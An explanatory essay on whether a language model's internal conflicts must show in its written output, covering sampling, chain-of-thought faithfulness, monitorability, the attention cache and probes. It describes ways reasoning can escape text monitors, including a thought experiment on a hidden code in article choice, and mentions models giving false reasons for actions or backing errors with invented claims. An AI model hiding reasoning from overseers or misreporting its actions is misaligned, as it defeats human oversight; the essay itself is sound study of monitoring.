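# Whether internal conflicts in language models must show in the text they write

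## How a language model writes, and what a conflict inside it would be

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one, as do software agents that browse the web, write code and send email on someone's behalf. The model acts only by writing text, whether that text is an answer, a search query or a command to delete a file. Producing each word takes a great deal of arithmetic, and different parts of that arithmetic can make different words more likely. Some people expect any conflict of this kind to show in the writing, since text is the model's only output. Others think a conflict can leave no trace in the text, and a third group thinks it depends on whether the task needs written reasoning. The question matters in practice because people oversee these systems largely by reading what they write.

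### From text to the next token

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through the network's layers in order. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to mix information from earlier positions in the text into later ones, then transforms the result. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

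At the top, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, then its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The tokens' probabilities depend only on the gaps between their scores. Suppose the text so far is "Mount Kilimanjaro is in" and only two tokens have a serious chance, "Tanzania" with a score of 5 and "Kenya" with a score of 3. The gap of 2 gives "Tanzania" a probability of about 88% and "Kenya" about 12%.

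Sampling software then picks one token at random according to the probabilities, usually after adjusting them. Dividing all the scores by a "temperature" below one shifts probability toward the highest-scoring tokens; a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between scores and raises Tanzania's probability to about 98%. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Another common adjustment, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to more than some threshold and discards the rest. The software appends the chosen token to the text, and the process repeats.

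Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, write this loop compactly:

y_t ~ M_θ( · | x, y_<t )  and  h_t = f_θ(x, y_<t)

Here x is the input, y_<t is everything the model has written before step t, and θ is the model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed. The first expression describes the draw of the next token, which is the only random step. The second describes the activations, which in principle are always the same for the same weights and text.

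The new token and the activations at earlier positions carry over from one step to the next. Later positions can use those activations through attention, but this route carries information only from lower layers to higher ones. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it down. The text records which token was drawn at each step, but not how probable it was relative to the alternatives.

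### Reasoning, answers and tool calls

A model can do only so much work on a problem in a single forward pass. For harder problems, it first writes out intermediate work, called a chain of thought (CoT). Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working in a hard maths problem, since the model writes an intermediate result and then uses it as input for the next step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce a long CoT before they answer or act. Some newer designs also run the same layers several times before writing a token, a technique called recurrent depth, and this extra computation leaves no text.

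A chain of thought consists of the same tokens as the rest of a model's output. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, illustrates this with gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. A marker token opens the reasoning, ordinary text follows, another marker opens the final answer, and a simple program separates the two. Tool calls are part of the same output, written in a set format that outside software reads and carries out, for example by running a search or executing code. In the gpt-oss format, according to OpenAI's documentation, most calls to a developer's own functions go into a third channel named "commentary".

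The provider decides who can read which part. A model's developers can read its raw chain of thought, but their customers mostly can't. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, explains that customers can request a summary but can't see the raw reasoning, although they pay for every token of it. Anthropic's equivalent guide, *Thinking*, describes a similar arrangement in which no setting returns the raw text, a separate model writes the summary, and recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 provide the summary only if the customer asks for it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its reasoning, though OpenAI advises against showing the reasoning to end users because it doesn't meet the same safety standards as the final answer.

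In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish four tiers of access: the internal computation, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that appears in the interface. Each step away from the computation can lose information. They warn, without having tested it, that a summary may remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, which are some of the likeliest places for a conflict to show. The visible text is everything the model writes that an overseer can read, including its chain of thought and tool calls, so a customer who gets a summary is not reading the visible text itself.

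### Three kinds of conflict

An internal conflict is a state in which processes inside the model favour incompatible outputs at the same time. A model about to describe a dog may split its odds between "big" and "large" without any conflict, because either word will do. "Tanzania" and "Kenya", as answers to the same question, can't both be right, but the odds alone still don't show whether there is a conflict. A split of 88 to 12 could come from two processes that favour different answers or from one process that produces an uncertain estimate.

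The simplest case is two stored facts that disagree. For example, some reference works in the training data might give a minor composer's birth year as 1741 and others as 1743, and the model may learn both. Researchers call this intra-memory conflict, and *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes it mainly to conflicting information in the training data.

What a model learned in training can also conflict with its prompt. For example, a user might paste in a travel brochure that places Kilimanjaro in Kenya and ask which country to fly to, when the model's training favours Tanzania. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this context-memory conflict and lists it in a standard classification alongside intra-memory conflict and contradictions between documents in the same prompt.

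A model's aims can conflict even when no fact is in dispute. Suppose someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. Developers train models to answer ordinary safety questions and to refuse requests for help making poisons, and this question resembles both. One process in the model might favour opening the reply with "Never", as in "Never mix bleach with...", while another favours "Sorry".

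### A contradiction in the input is something else

It's easy to confuse a conflict with a contradiction in what the model has been given. Tang and colleagues, who work with models that take images as well as text, have a useful pair of terms for this. An objective conflict exists when the sources available to the model, meaning the image, the text and its stored knowledge, support incompatible facts. It is there before the model has written a word. An effective conflict exists when the model, at a particular step, actually relies on incompatible information and its internal state reflects that. The first does not guarantee the second, which they express as a probability:

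P(effective conflict at step t | objective conflict) < 1

A model might simply take the brochure's word, with whatever it learned about Tanzania playing no part.

A model's report of a disagreement can also be mistaken for a conflict inside the model. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts contradictions within the supplied text into six types, among them misinformation, facts that have changed over time, and differences of perspective. A model that summarises two contradictory documents may write that they disagree about a date, but that sentence describes the documents and is not evidence of a conflict inside the model. The question about cleaning products, by contrast, contains no contradiction.

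Settling whether conflicts must show in a model's text requires some evidence of conflict that does not come from that text. To find effective conflicts, Tang and colleagues had a language model mark the conflicting passages in the reasoning that their test models wrote. This is a practical way to label thousands of steps, but it would miss any conflict that did not appear in the text. *Where Knowledge Collides* defines intra-memory conflict as a model giving different responses to similar inputs. Under that definition, a conflict between stored facts always shows in the output, so whether it must show is no longer an open question.

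### Four senses of "surfacing"

A conflict surfaces when it shows in the visible text, but people mean several things by "shows". The brochure example can illustrate each meaning.

In the plainest sense, a conflict shows in the text when the model states it. The model writes in its reasoning or its answer that the mountain is in Tanzania but the brochure places it in Kenya. A reader can recognize the conflict from that one text without special skill.

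A text can also show a conflict without stating it. For example, a model might start planning a flight to Nairobi, stop, write "wait", and plan one to Tanzania instead. Hesitation and reversal are weaker evidence than an explicit statement of the conflict, because a model may also write "wait" when it corrects an arithmetic mistake. A summary may also omit them and show only a confident plan for Tanzania.

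Sometimes a conflict shows only as variation across many samples. Each text is clean and sure of itself, but one run says Tanzania and another says Kenya. No single text gives anything away, so the reader has to run the model repeatedly, or reword the question, and compare. If the losing answer has probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

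If "Kenya" has a 12% chance of appearing in each run, ten runs will include it at least once about 72% of the time. At 0.1%, that falls to about 1%, and it takes roughly 700 runs to have a 50% chance of seeing it. Someone watching an agent at work normally sees only one run. Variation can also have causes other than conflict, most obviously plain uncertainty.

Finally, a conflict may show only in the probabilities or the activations and not surface in the text at all. The brochure might raise the probability of "Kenya" from almost zero to 3%, and the software might still draw "Tanzania". Or the brochure might not change the probabilities noticeably, but leave a pattern in the activations that could be detected by a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from the activations. Whether a conflict belongs to this case or to variation across samples depends partly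 on the sampling settings. If "Tanzania" has a probability of 97% and the top-p threshold is 95%, the software discards "Kenya" before the draw, and no number of runs of that prompt will produce it at that step.

Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether conflicts must show. One might count a difference between the first run and the seven-hundredth as showing a conflict, while the other might require a sentence that states it.

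### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is how far the chain of thought reflects the factors that produced the output. Under Li and colleagues' strict definition, the activations must encode what a reasoning step says, and that encoding must help to cause the output. Researchers often use an easier test, such as planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

A monitor is a person or a second model that reads a model's text, actions or activations to detect misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict accurately a specified property of an agent's actions, such as whether they will do harm. Monitorability in this sense depends on the monitor as well as the agent, and the paper gives the example of a model whose output is faithful but in French, with a monitor that knows no French.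 The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines the term more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and any other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, also from AISI, defines an agent as monitorable to the extent that someone can catch it doing something undesirable.

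Guan and colleagues quantify their definition by multiplying the share of true cases that the monitor flags by the share of harmless cases that it lets pass. A monitor that decides by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. One that flags everything catches every true case but scores zero, because it lets no harmless cases pass.

The French example shows faithfulness without monitorability. The reverse also happens. An agent's chain of thought might give a false reason for deleting a log file, but a monitor could still catch the deletion by reading the tool call.

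Whether a conflict surfaces in the text is a separate matter from both. Suppose the model writes "Tanzania", gives a sound reason, and would have written exactly the same text without the brochure. A chain of thought that never mentions the brochure can then be faithful even though there was a conflict, because the brochure did not affect the output. The omission hardly matters to someone booking a flight, but it matters more if the process that lost was pushing the model towards deleting the log, because that process might win on another run.

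## The case that a conflict must show in the text

The simplest reason to expect conflicts to show is that a model has no other way to act. In steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A model affects the world only through the tokens it writes.
2. A conflict that matters must change what the model does.
3. So a conflict that matters must change the tokens.
4. So someone who reads the tokens can see the conflict.

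The first step is true of the systems described above, and the second is close to a definition. If the travel brochure leaves the answer "Tanzania" exactly as likely as before, the conflict didn't matter to that answer, and the argument doesn't cover the conflict.

The problem is in the third step, because "change the tokens" can mean two things. A conflict that matters must change the probabilities of the texts the model might write, but it needn't change the text the model does write. In the earlier case, the brochure raises the probability of "Kenya" to 3%. Suppose that probability would otherwise be zero, and that an ideal reader knows both sets of probabilities exactly. The reader sees one answer and has to guess whether the model had the brochure, with even odds beforehand. "Kenya" would prove that it did, but the model gives that answer only 3% of the time even with the brochure, and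 "Tanzania" is almost no evidence either way. With the best strategy, the reader guesses right 51.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The fourth step has a gap even when the text does change, because the reader sees only the version that the model wrote. If the model writes "Kenya", the customer may get a fluent itinerary through Nairobi, with no indication that Tanzania was a candidate. The argument therefore depends on a further premise, legibility, which is that the change must be recognisable to a reader as a sign of conflict. A commenter on the forum post *Unfaithful Chain of Thought as Nudged Reasoning* praises it for drawing out a similar assumption, that a chain of thought should mention any information that influences the answer. The first three steps don't support either premise.

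In a comment on *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight*, a post by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger, the writer Gwern offered a thought experiment about how legibility could fail. A model has two candidate answers to 42 × 42. By chance, an "a" earlier in its reply makes the lower answer slightly more likely, and an "an" makes the higher one more likely. If training rewards a reply that contains "a" and the correct, lower answer, it strengthens this link, and the choice of article gradually becomes a private code that a human reader would not notice. A later comment in the thread cites a test in which paraphrasing parts of a large model's reasoning did not appear to reduce its accuracy, which would be surprising if the model relied heavily on a code like this.

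Information theory doesn't close the gap either. A personal essay, *Instrumental Goals and Hidden Codes in RLHF'd Language Models* (2024), asserts that hidden goals "leak through token distributions" and offers this inequality:

I(H; M | C) ≤ min{ H(M | C), log |V|^L }

The left side is the information that the output M gives about the hidden objectives H in a context C. The right side has two upper bounds on that information: the entropy of the output, which measures how unpredictable it is, and the capacity of L tokens from a vocabulary of size |V|. With a vocabulary of 100,000, each token could reveal up to about 16.6 bits, but a model whose text revealed nothing would also satisfy the inequality. To show that the text must reveal the objectives, the essay would need a lower bound, which it doesn't give.

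### Many chances to show

The argument is much stronger for a model that makes many choices. Suppose the losing process wins 2% of the time and the model makes 100 independent choices in one piece of work. The formula for repeated runs then gives the chance that the losing process shows at least once:

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

With 200 choices it is 98%, and an agent on a long software task could easily make that many. Repetition also makes a conflict easier to notice. A reader has nothing to compare a single itinerary with, but if an agent books 99 trips up Kilimanjaro through Tanzania and one through Kenya, the reader can see which one is different.

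In practice the probability won't be the same for every choice. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the general formula, in which query i has its own probability p_i of producing some unwanted behaviour:

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n)

A model could behave well through thousands of test queries and then misbehave somewhere among the billions it handles after release. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per query has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million queries. So even a very one-sided conflict will probably show in some text, if the weaker side has any chance of determining what the model writes and someone can find the one text in a million where it does.

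*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) contains a real example of an answer that a reader of a single run would probably miss. Researchers asked an open-weight model 210 times whether to walk or drive, using several versions of the prompt. The right answer was "drive". The model answered "walk" 194 times and "drive" ten times, and gave no answer in the other six runs, so a run picked at random had about a 5% chance of giving "drive". When the prompt demanded a fixed answer format, the model chose "walk" every time.

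Those ten answers don't prove that a process favouring "drive" was losing in the other runs. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) illustrates the general point with a guessing game. A model is asked to reveal a secret number it has supposedly picked, and it answers "7". If the text was the same in every run up to that answer, so were the activations, and no run can have settled on its own number beforehand. The paper calls the mistake of reading a later report back into an earlier state "deferred commitment". A model that writes "I nearly said drive" after answering "walk" may be making up a history in the same way.

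Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested whether more samples bring a hidden influence to light. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a different answer from the one the model had first chosen, so the hint worked much like the travel brochure. They then kept the samples in which the model switched to the hinted answer. If n samples switched and c of those mention the hint in their reasoning, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

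faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one small model, while two others stayed below 0.5. When the hint was tucked into metadata, or took the form of black squares marking the right option, extra samples made little difference in the small models. A larger reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, did improve on all three kinds. Repetition can only magnify a chance that is already there, and for some influences on some models that chance seems to be close to zero.

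Repetition also gives the monitor more chances to make mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava used a second model to judge whether a text mentioned the hint. Only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned it, and it caught only 31% of the texts that did. A monitor that wrongly flags 2% of clean texts has an 87% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a hundred of them, the same figure that made the argument look strong.

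### When one choice affects the next

The 87% figure assumes that the model makes each choice independently. If the losing process instead won every choice in 2% of runs and none in the rest, its average share of the choices would still be 2%, but the chance of seeing it in a given run would also be 2%, however long the run. Even in the runs where it won, the reader would find no inconsistency, because all the choices would point the same way. A weaker dependence between choices also keeps the chance of seeing it low. If the losing process starts with a 2% chance and each loss halves its chance in the next choice, the chance that it ever shows is only about 4%, even over a million choices.

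Language models tend to stick to what they have written. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which earlier answers to moral questions were planted in the models' own turns. Some were answers that the model gave only in a minority of cases, so a newly sampled answer would often have been different. When models saw only the planted answer, they switched away from it 53% as often as newly sampled answers would have differed from it. When they also saw a written rationale, they switched 37% to 40% as often. So if a process that usually loses determines an early choice, the rest of the text may stay consistent with that choice.

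A model's earlier answer can affect its next one even when the two questions are different. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) describes a test that put either "Yes" or "No" in a model's previous turn and measured how that one token shifted its answer to a second question. The conversation contained no instruction to be consistent. The earlier answer left a similar pattern in the activations regardless of topic, but its effect on the next answer depended on the model's size and training, so no single correction to the 87% would suit every model.

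In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), models favoured their own first answer when they could see it, but the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. This looks more like a drive for self-consistency than a tendency to favour any answer in the context.

Models will even defend an early mistake that they can recognise as one. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then backed it up with false claims. When tested separately, ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured how much one fabricated claim raises the risk that the next will be fabricated too. The factor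 rose from 1.08 in the smallest model of one family to 1.71 in a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's uncertainty about its next token jumped at the first fabrication, then halved within one token. A fabrication isn't necessarily a conflict, but if conflicts follow the same course, the signs of hesitation could be very brief.

A monitor can get independent answers by asking the same question in separate conversations. Someone who has only the log of a single agent run can't do that, and a hundred choices in that log may give far fewer than a hundred independent chances for a conflict to show.

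### What people give away and models can't

Part of the argument's appeal may come from experience with people. Someone who says one thing and wants another may blush, shift in their chair, pause too long or let the wrong word slip out. Only the last of these signs is in the words themselves. A model has no face or posture, and a standard model doesn't pause longer over difficult choices, because it runs all its layers for every token.

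The fact that a model's only channel is text supports the argument in one way. Someone observing a person has to watch several channels at once and records few of them. A model's overseer can keep a complete log of the text, and any effect a conflict has outside the model has to pass through that text.

But the channels that models lack also make people readable. A blush is informative because it is harder to control than speech and because an observer can compare it with what the person is saying. Developers train a model's text, and an ordinary reader has nothing to compare it with. A conflict that doesn't change the text therefore has no outward sign, whereas a person's conflict can show in their face even if it doesn't affect what they say. The nearest thing to a second channel is a probe, which few readers have.

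Roger preferred a comparison with a person whose thoughts others can read. He suggested that an adult could easily deceive a group of five-year-olds, but not if the children could see the adult's every thought from the start. The adult's best hope would be self-deception, in which unconscious processes act on something the conscious mind doesn't know. He expected a model trained only to predict human text to have an even harder time escaping supervision than that adult, though he thought reinforcement learning (training by reward) could make a model's thoughts harder to read. The comparison works only if the relevant thinking happens in the chain of thought, which is disputed.

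### Who has held this view

Hardly anyone argues in print, without qualification, that a model's internal conflicts must show in its text. The 2024 essay on hidden codes, a short personal piece, comes closest. More careful writers treat readable reasoning as something to engineer, or as a hypothesis about certain kinds of system.

In 2022, Tamera Lanham proposed "externalized reasoning oversight", which means getting a model to reason in text and supervising that reasoning. As Roger describes it in *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, the plan relied on making models whose reasoning is "authentic", meaning complete, straightforward and causally responsible for the output. The research would have had little purpose if models already had to reason this way. Lanham and colleagues later tested the idea in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* and found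 that models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and not at all for others.

Roger's own version drops the requirement that the text contain the complete reasoning, but keeps the condition that it hide no crucial information. He hypothesized that the first AI systems able to automate all cognitive work would be built around language models, that these models couldn't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in one forward pass, and that they would solve complex tasks by writing English. He put the probability at around 20%, assuming such systems arrive before 2030, and warned that they would not be safe by default.

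In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a related case for agents that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals in readable text. An overseer can inspect the stored goals, but inspecting them doesn't reveal what competes inside the model during each call.

Researchers assume that a chain of thought explains the model much more often than they argue for it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

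Recent defenders of reading the chain of thought make a weaker claim. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR reports experiments suggesting that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Korbak and colleagues argue that sufficiently hard tasks force some reasoning into the text, but that other relevant reasoning may never appear there. Even on these tasks, they write, the visible reasoning could look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden.

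## The case that a conflict can leave no trace in the text

It is easier to show that a conflict can leave no trace than that it must leave one, because one workable way for it to leave none is enough. The way language models compute allows for several. The stronger version of the claim is that a conflict might not change the text at all, and the weaker version is that it might change the text in a way no reader would recognise as a conflict.

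### Settled within one forward pass

A language model does many computations in a forward pass before it outputs a token. gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, has 36 layers with 64 attention heads each, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An attention head is a small unit that picks out information from earlier positions. The heads and the other components all add their results to one running list of 2,880 numbers, and after the last layer the model uses that list to compute the scores for the next token.

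Because all contributions go into the same list, opposing ones can cancel. Suppose the travel brochure is in the prompt, and heads in layer 25 that copy from it raise the score of "Kenya" by 4. In layer 30, heads that draw on what the model learned in training lower it by 4. "Kenya" then has the same score it would have had without the brochure. The arithmetic in a real network is messier, because the network rescales the list between layers. But when the contributions do cancel, the conflict is over before the model writes the next token, and rerunning the model any number of times won't reveal it at this step.

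Conflicts of this general kind occur. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traced one in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to a few attention heads in its later layers. But exact cancellation would be a coincidence. Usually the losing side will still affect the scores, and what a reader sees depends on how the software uses those scores to choose a token.

### What the draw throws away

Say "Tanzania" finishes with a score of 2.0 and "Kenya" with 1.5, and no other token has a serious chance. The softmax gives

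p(Tanzania) = e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 4.48) ≈ 62%

which leaves 38% for "Kenya". If the software draws "Tanzania", the text contains that word, with no sign of the 38% or of what the other candidate was. A model that gave "Tanzania" 99.9% would have produced the same text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) puts this in general terms: whatever the last layer represented beyond the chosen word, including real ambiguity about the right next step, disappears when the software picks a token.

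Even when a model is conflicted, a clean answer can be mild evidence that it isn't. Suppose a reader knows that the model is either split 62 to 38 in favor of Tanzania or 99.9% sure of it, and thinks the two equally likely. After seeing "Tanzania", the reader should lower the probability of a split from 50% to 38%.

With a split this even and the probabilities unadjusted, ten runs have a 99% chance of including "Kenya" at least once. At temperature zero, however, the software always takes the most likely token, so in principle "Kenya" never appears in any number of runs. The text changes only if "Kenya" becomes the most likely token. Raising its score from 1.5 to 1.9 brings its probability to 47.5% but leaves the text the same. Raising it to 2.1 changes the answer to "Kenya", stated as confidently as the previous answer.

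Once a token is drawn, the text does not show the uncertainty behind the choice, but some of it remains in the model because the software keeps many of the numbers computed before the draw.

### The attention cache

When a model processes a token, each layer computes lists of numbers called keys and values for that position. The keys are used to calculate how much weight later positions give to that position, and the values are the information they receive from it. The software stores both in the attention cache, or KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

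A conflict could travel through the cache like this:

1. As the model processes the brochure, its activations come to reflect a mismatch between the brochure's "Kenya" and the "Tanzania" it learned in training. The software stores the keys and values.
2. The model starts its reply with a token that has nothing to do with the mismatch, such as "Sure".
3. Thirty tokens later, a higher layer reads the stored values from the brochure's position.
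4. What it reads tips the choice of airport.

None of the thirty tokens mentions the mismatch. A model can act on the world only through its tokens, but it can influence its own later computation in other ways too. The argument that conflicts must show in the text rests on the first point, which is true but doesn't cover what happens between one token and the next.

The cache is private only in the sense that a person reading the text can't calculate it in their head. Anyone who has the weights and the text can rebuild it, since together they determine the activations.

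Changing the cache while keeping the text the same can show how much information passes through the cache. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary of each block, and continue with the block deleted. The model computes the cached activations for a summary while it can still attend to the whole block. In one test, the researchers kept the summaries that a version of the model Qwen3-8B had written but recomputed their cache without the blocks. Accuracy on 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. The model had been using information in the cache that a reader of the summaries couldn't see, although part of the fall may have occurred because training hadn't prepared the model for recomputed caches.

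The same researchers planted a random five-digit passcode in a block and trained a probe to read it from the cached activations of the summary, whose text had nothing to do with the passcode. The probe got 60% to 70% of the digits right, compared with 10% by chance. Some of the passcode also reached the next summary, which the model processed after the block was gone. A probe on that summary got 27% of the digits right in the smaller of two models and 23% in the larger. On a summary that came before the block, a probe did no better than chance.

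*KV-Repurpose* (2026) describes a leak of this kind that its developers found by accident. They had stored the cache for a passage to reuse in other prompts, and a model occasionally reproduced a family name that had appeared before the passage but not in it.

A change made only in the cache can also alter what a model says about itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a pattern for a concept such as "love" or "death" to the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model while it processed a short exchange with fixed text. They then removed the pattern and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Without the document, the injection raised the probability only from 0.2% to 0.3%,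 and a reader would have concluded that it did nothing. Yet the activations showed a clear signal, which peaked around layer 60 of 64 and faded in the last two or three layers.

An injected pattern isn't a natural conflict, and some of this effect may come from disturbing the model in general. Injection also shifted the answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points. The explanatory document made detection worse in a larger model from another family.

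The cache can also hold information that the model doesn't use. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "fright", a probe on the line break could often predict the word that would end the second line, such as "night". To see whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line then took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. In the other models they tested, the swap had almost no effect, because those models took the rhyme directly from the word "fright". Finding a losing option in the cache with a probe therefore doesn't show that the option will influence anything later.

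The cache also has a structural limit. Attention carries information only from lower layers to higher ones, so every step through the cache goes up at least one layer. In a model with 36 layers, reasoning that never passes through a token can have at most 36 such steps, however long the text gets.

### How much a token can carry

With a vocabulary of 200,000, a token carries at most log₂(200,000) ≈ 17.6 bits of information, and it carries that much only if all 200,000 are equally likely. The draw between "Tanzania" at 62% and "Kenya" at 38% carries about 0.96 bits. The cache is far bigger. In gpt-oss-120b, which has a vocabulary of about 201,000, the 64 heads in each layer share eight sets of keys and values, so the number of stored values per position is

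36 layers × 8 sets × 64 numbers × 2 (key and value) = 36,864

Converting these numbers into bits is less straightforward. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a list of 2,560 activations, a gap of about 2,700 times. That figure counts 16 bits of storage for each activation, much of which could be noise. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a more careful comparison, between log₂|V| for a token from a vocabulary of size |V| and

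d × B_eff

for the activations, where d is how many there are in the list and B_eff is how many bits of each are reliable. Even at one reliable bit for every ten numbers, the running list of 2,880 in gpt-oss-120b would hold 288 bits, about 16 times as much as a token can.

A model's activations hold more information than its text can record, so written reasoning has to be selective. But this limit doesn't force the text to omit any particular fact. If a model is choosing between two countries as its answer, which one it rejected is a single bit of information, and it could report that in a dozen tokens. A model with plenty of room to mention a conflict may still leave it out.

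### One text, many causes

Suppose tokens could carry much more. Working back from a text to its cause would still be difficult, because different processes can produce the same text. Bayes' rule makes this precise. For a reader who sees some text T,

P(conflict | T) / P(no conflict | T) = [P(T | conflict) / P(T | no conflict)] × [P(conflict) / P(no conflict)]

If T is equally likely with or without a conflict, the first bracket equals 1, and reading T leaves the odds where they were.

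*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for √144. The model might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply a procedure for square roots, match the question to similar ones from training, or do all of these at once. The answer is "12" in every case, and the written working doesn't show which of these the model did. In a test the paper cites, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning, and the model still answered 12.

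In one study, researchers examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model's activations showed it using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying. A model that really used the schoolbook method could have given the same explanation.

The many-to-one argument is strongest when a reader has only one log. Two processes that produce the same text on one prompt may well differ on another, so an experimenter can take the brochure out of the prompt, or change "Kenya" to "Uganda", and see whether the answers shift. In principle, text alone is enough to tell two processes apart unless their probabilities match for every possible text on every possible prompt.

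### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues conclude more broadly that a chain of thought is not in itself an explanation of the computation behind an answer. They count it as faithful only if the written steps are sound, actually influence the answer, and disclose all the relevant causes. They doubt that text can usually do this, because text is sequential and a transformer, the standard design for language models, does many things in parallel. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may simultaneously recall the answer, recognise 24 from the eight times table and compute the division. A written account that starts with how many threes go into 24 describes at most one of these processes. If written reasoning tends to follow a single route, it could easily leave out a competing route that didn't determine the answer.

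Sometimes the text shows that something happened but doesn't show what it was. In one reported kind of case, a model's reasoning gives the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then later uses the correct value of 13 without comment. An attentive reader will notice the change but can't tell from the text how the model got from one number to the other.

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on parallel computation comes mainly from smaller models. They don't require the text to match the computation step for step, and they would keep using chains of thought for communication. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) goes further and places the reasoning itself in the activations. The philosopher Kristina Šekrst takes a similar view of more capable models in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), likening their written reasoning to "a kind of press release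 issued after the decision".

Zaman and Srivastava object that an incomplete account isn't necessarily a false one, and one of their experiments is hard to square with the press-release picture. They took the reasoning c_h that a model wrote when its prompt contained a hint, choosing cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint. They then put that reasoning into the prompt without the hint, x, in place of the model's original reasoning, c. The indirect effect is the average change in the probability p of the hinted answer:

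indirect effect = E[ p(x, c_h) − p(x, c) ]

For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, this was clearly different from zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The written reasoning was doing some of the work, which a press release issued after the decision couldn't do. They also measured the direct effect, by keeping the original reasoning and adding the hint to the prompt, x_h:

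direct effect = E[ p(x_h, c) − p(x, c) ]

The hint's direct effect on the answer, which bypassed the written reasoning, was often about as large as its indirect effect through that reasoning. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata in the prompt gave the answer away, and the indirect effect was generally larger when black squares marked the answer.

The indirect effect is an example of the weaker kind of invisibility. The hint left a trace, since it altered the reasoning enough to change the answer, but the text doesn't mention the hint.

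### Conflicts that never change anything

Someone who believes that conflicts must show in the text can reply that if a conflict never alters any text, on any prompt and with any sampling settings, it never alters anything the model does. On this view, they can concede that such conflicts exist without giving up anything that matters to an overseer.

The reply is sound but hard to use, because nobody can check every prompt. We can learn from a log only that a conflict has had no consequences so far. A conflict that had no effect on the last million texts might still decide the next one, and further training might strengthen the side that has always lost.

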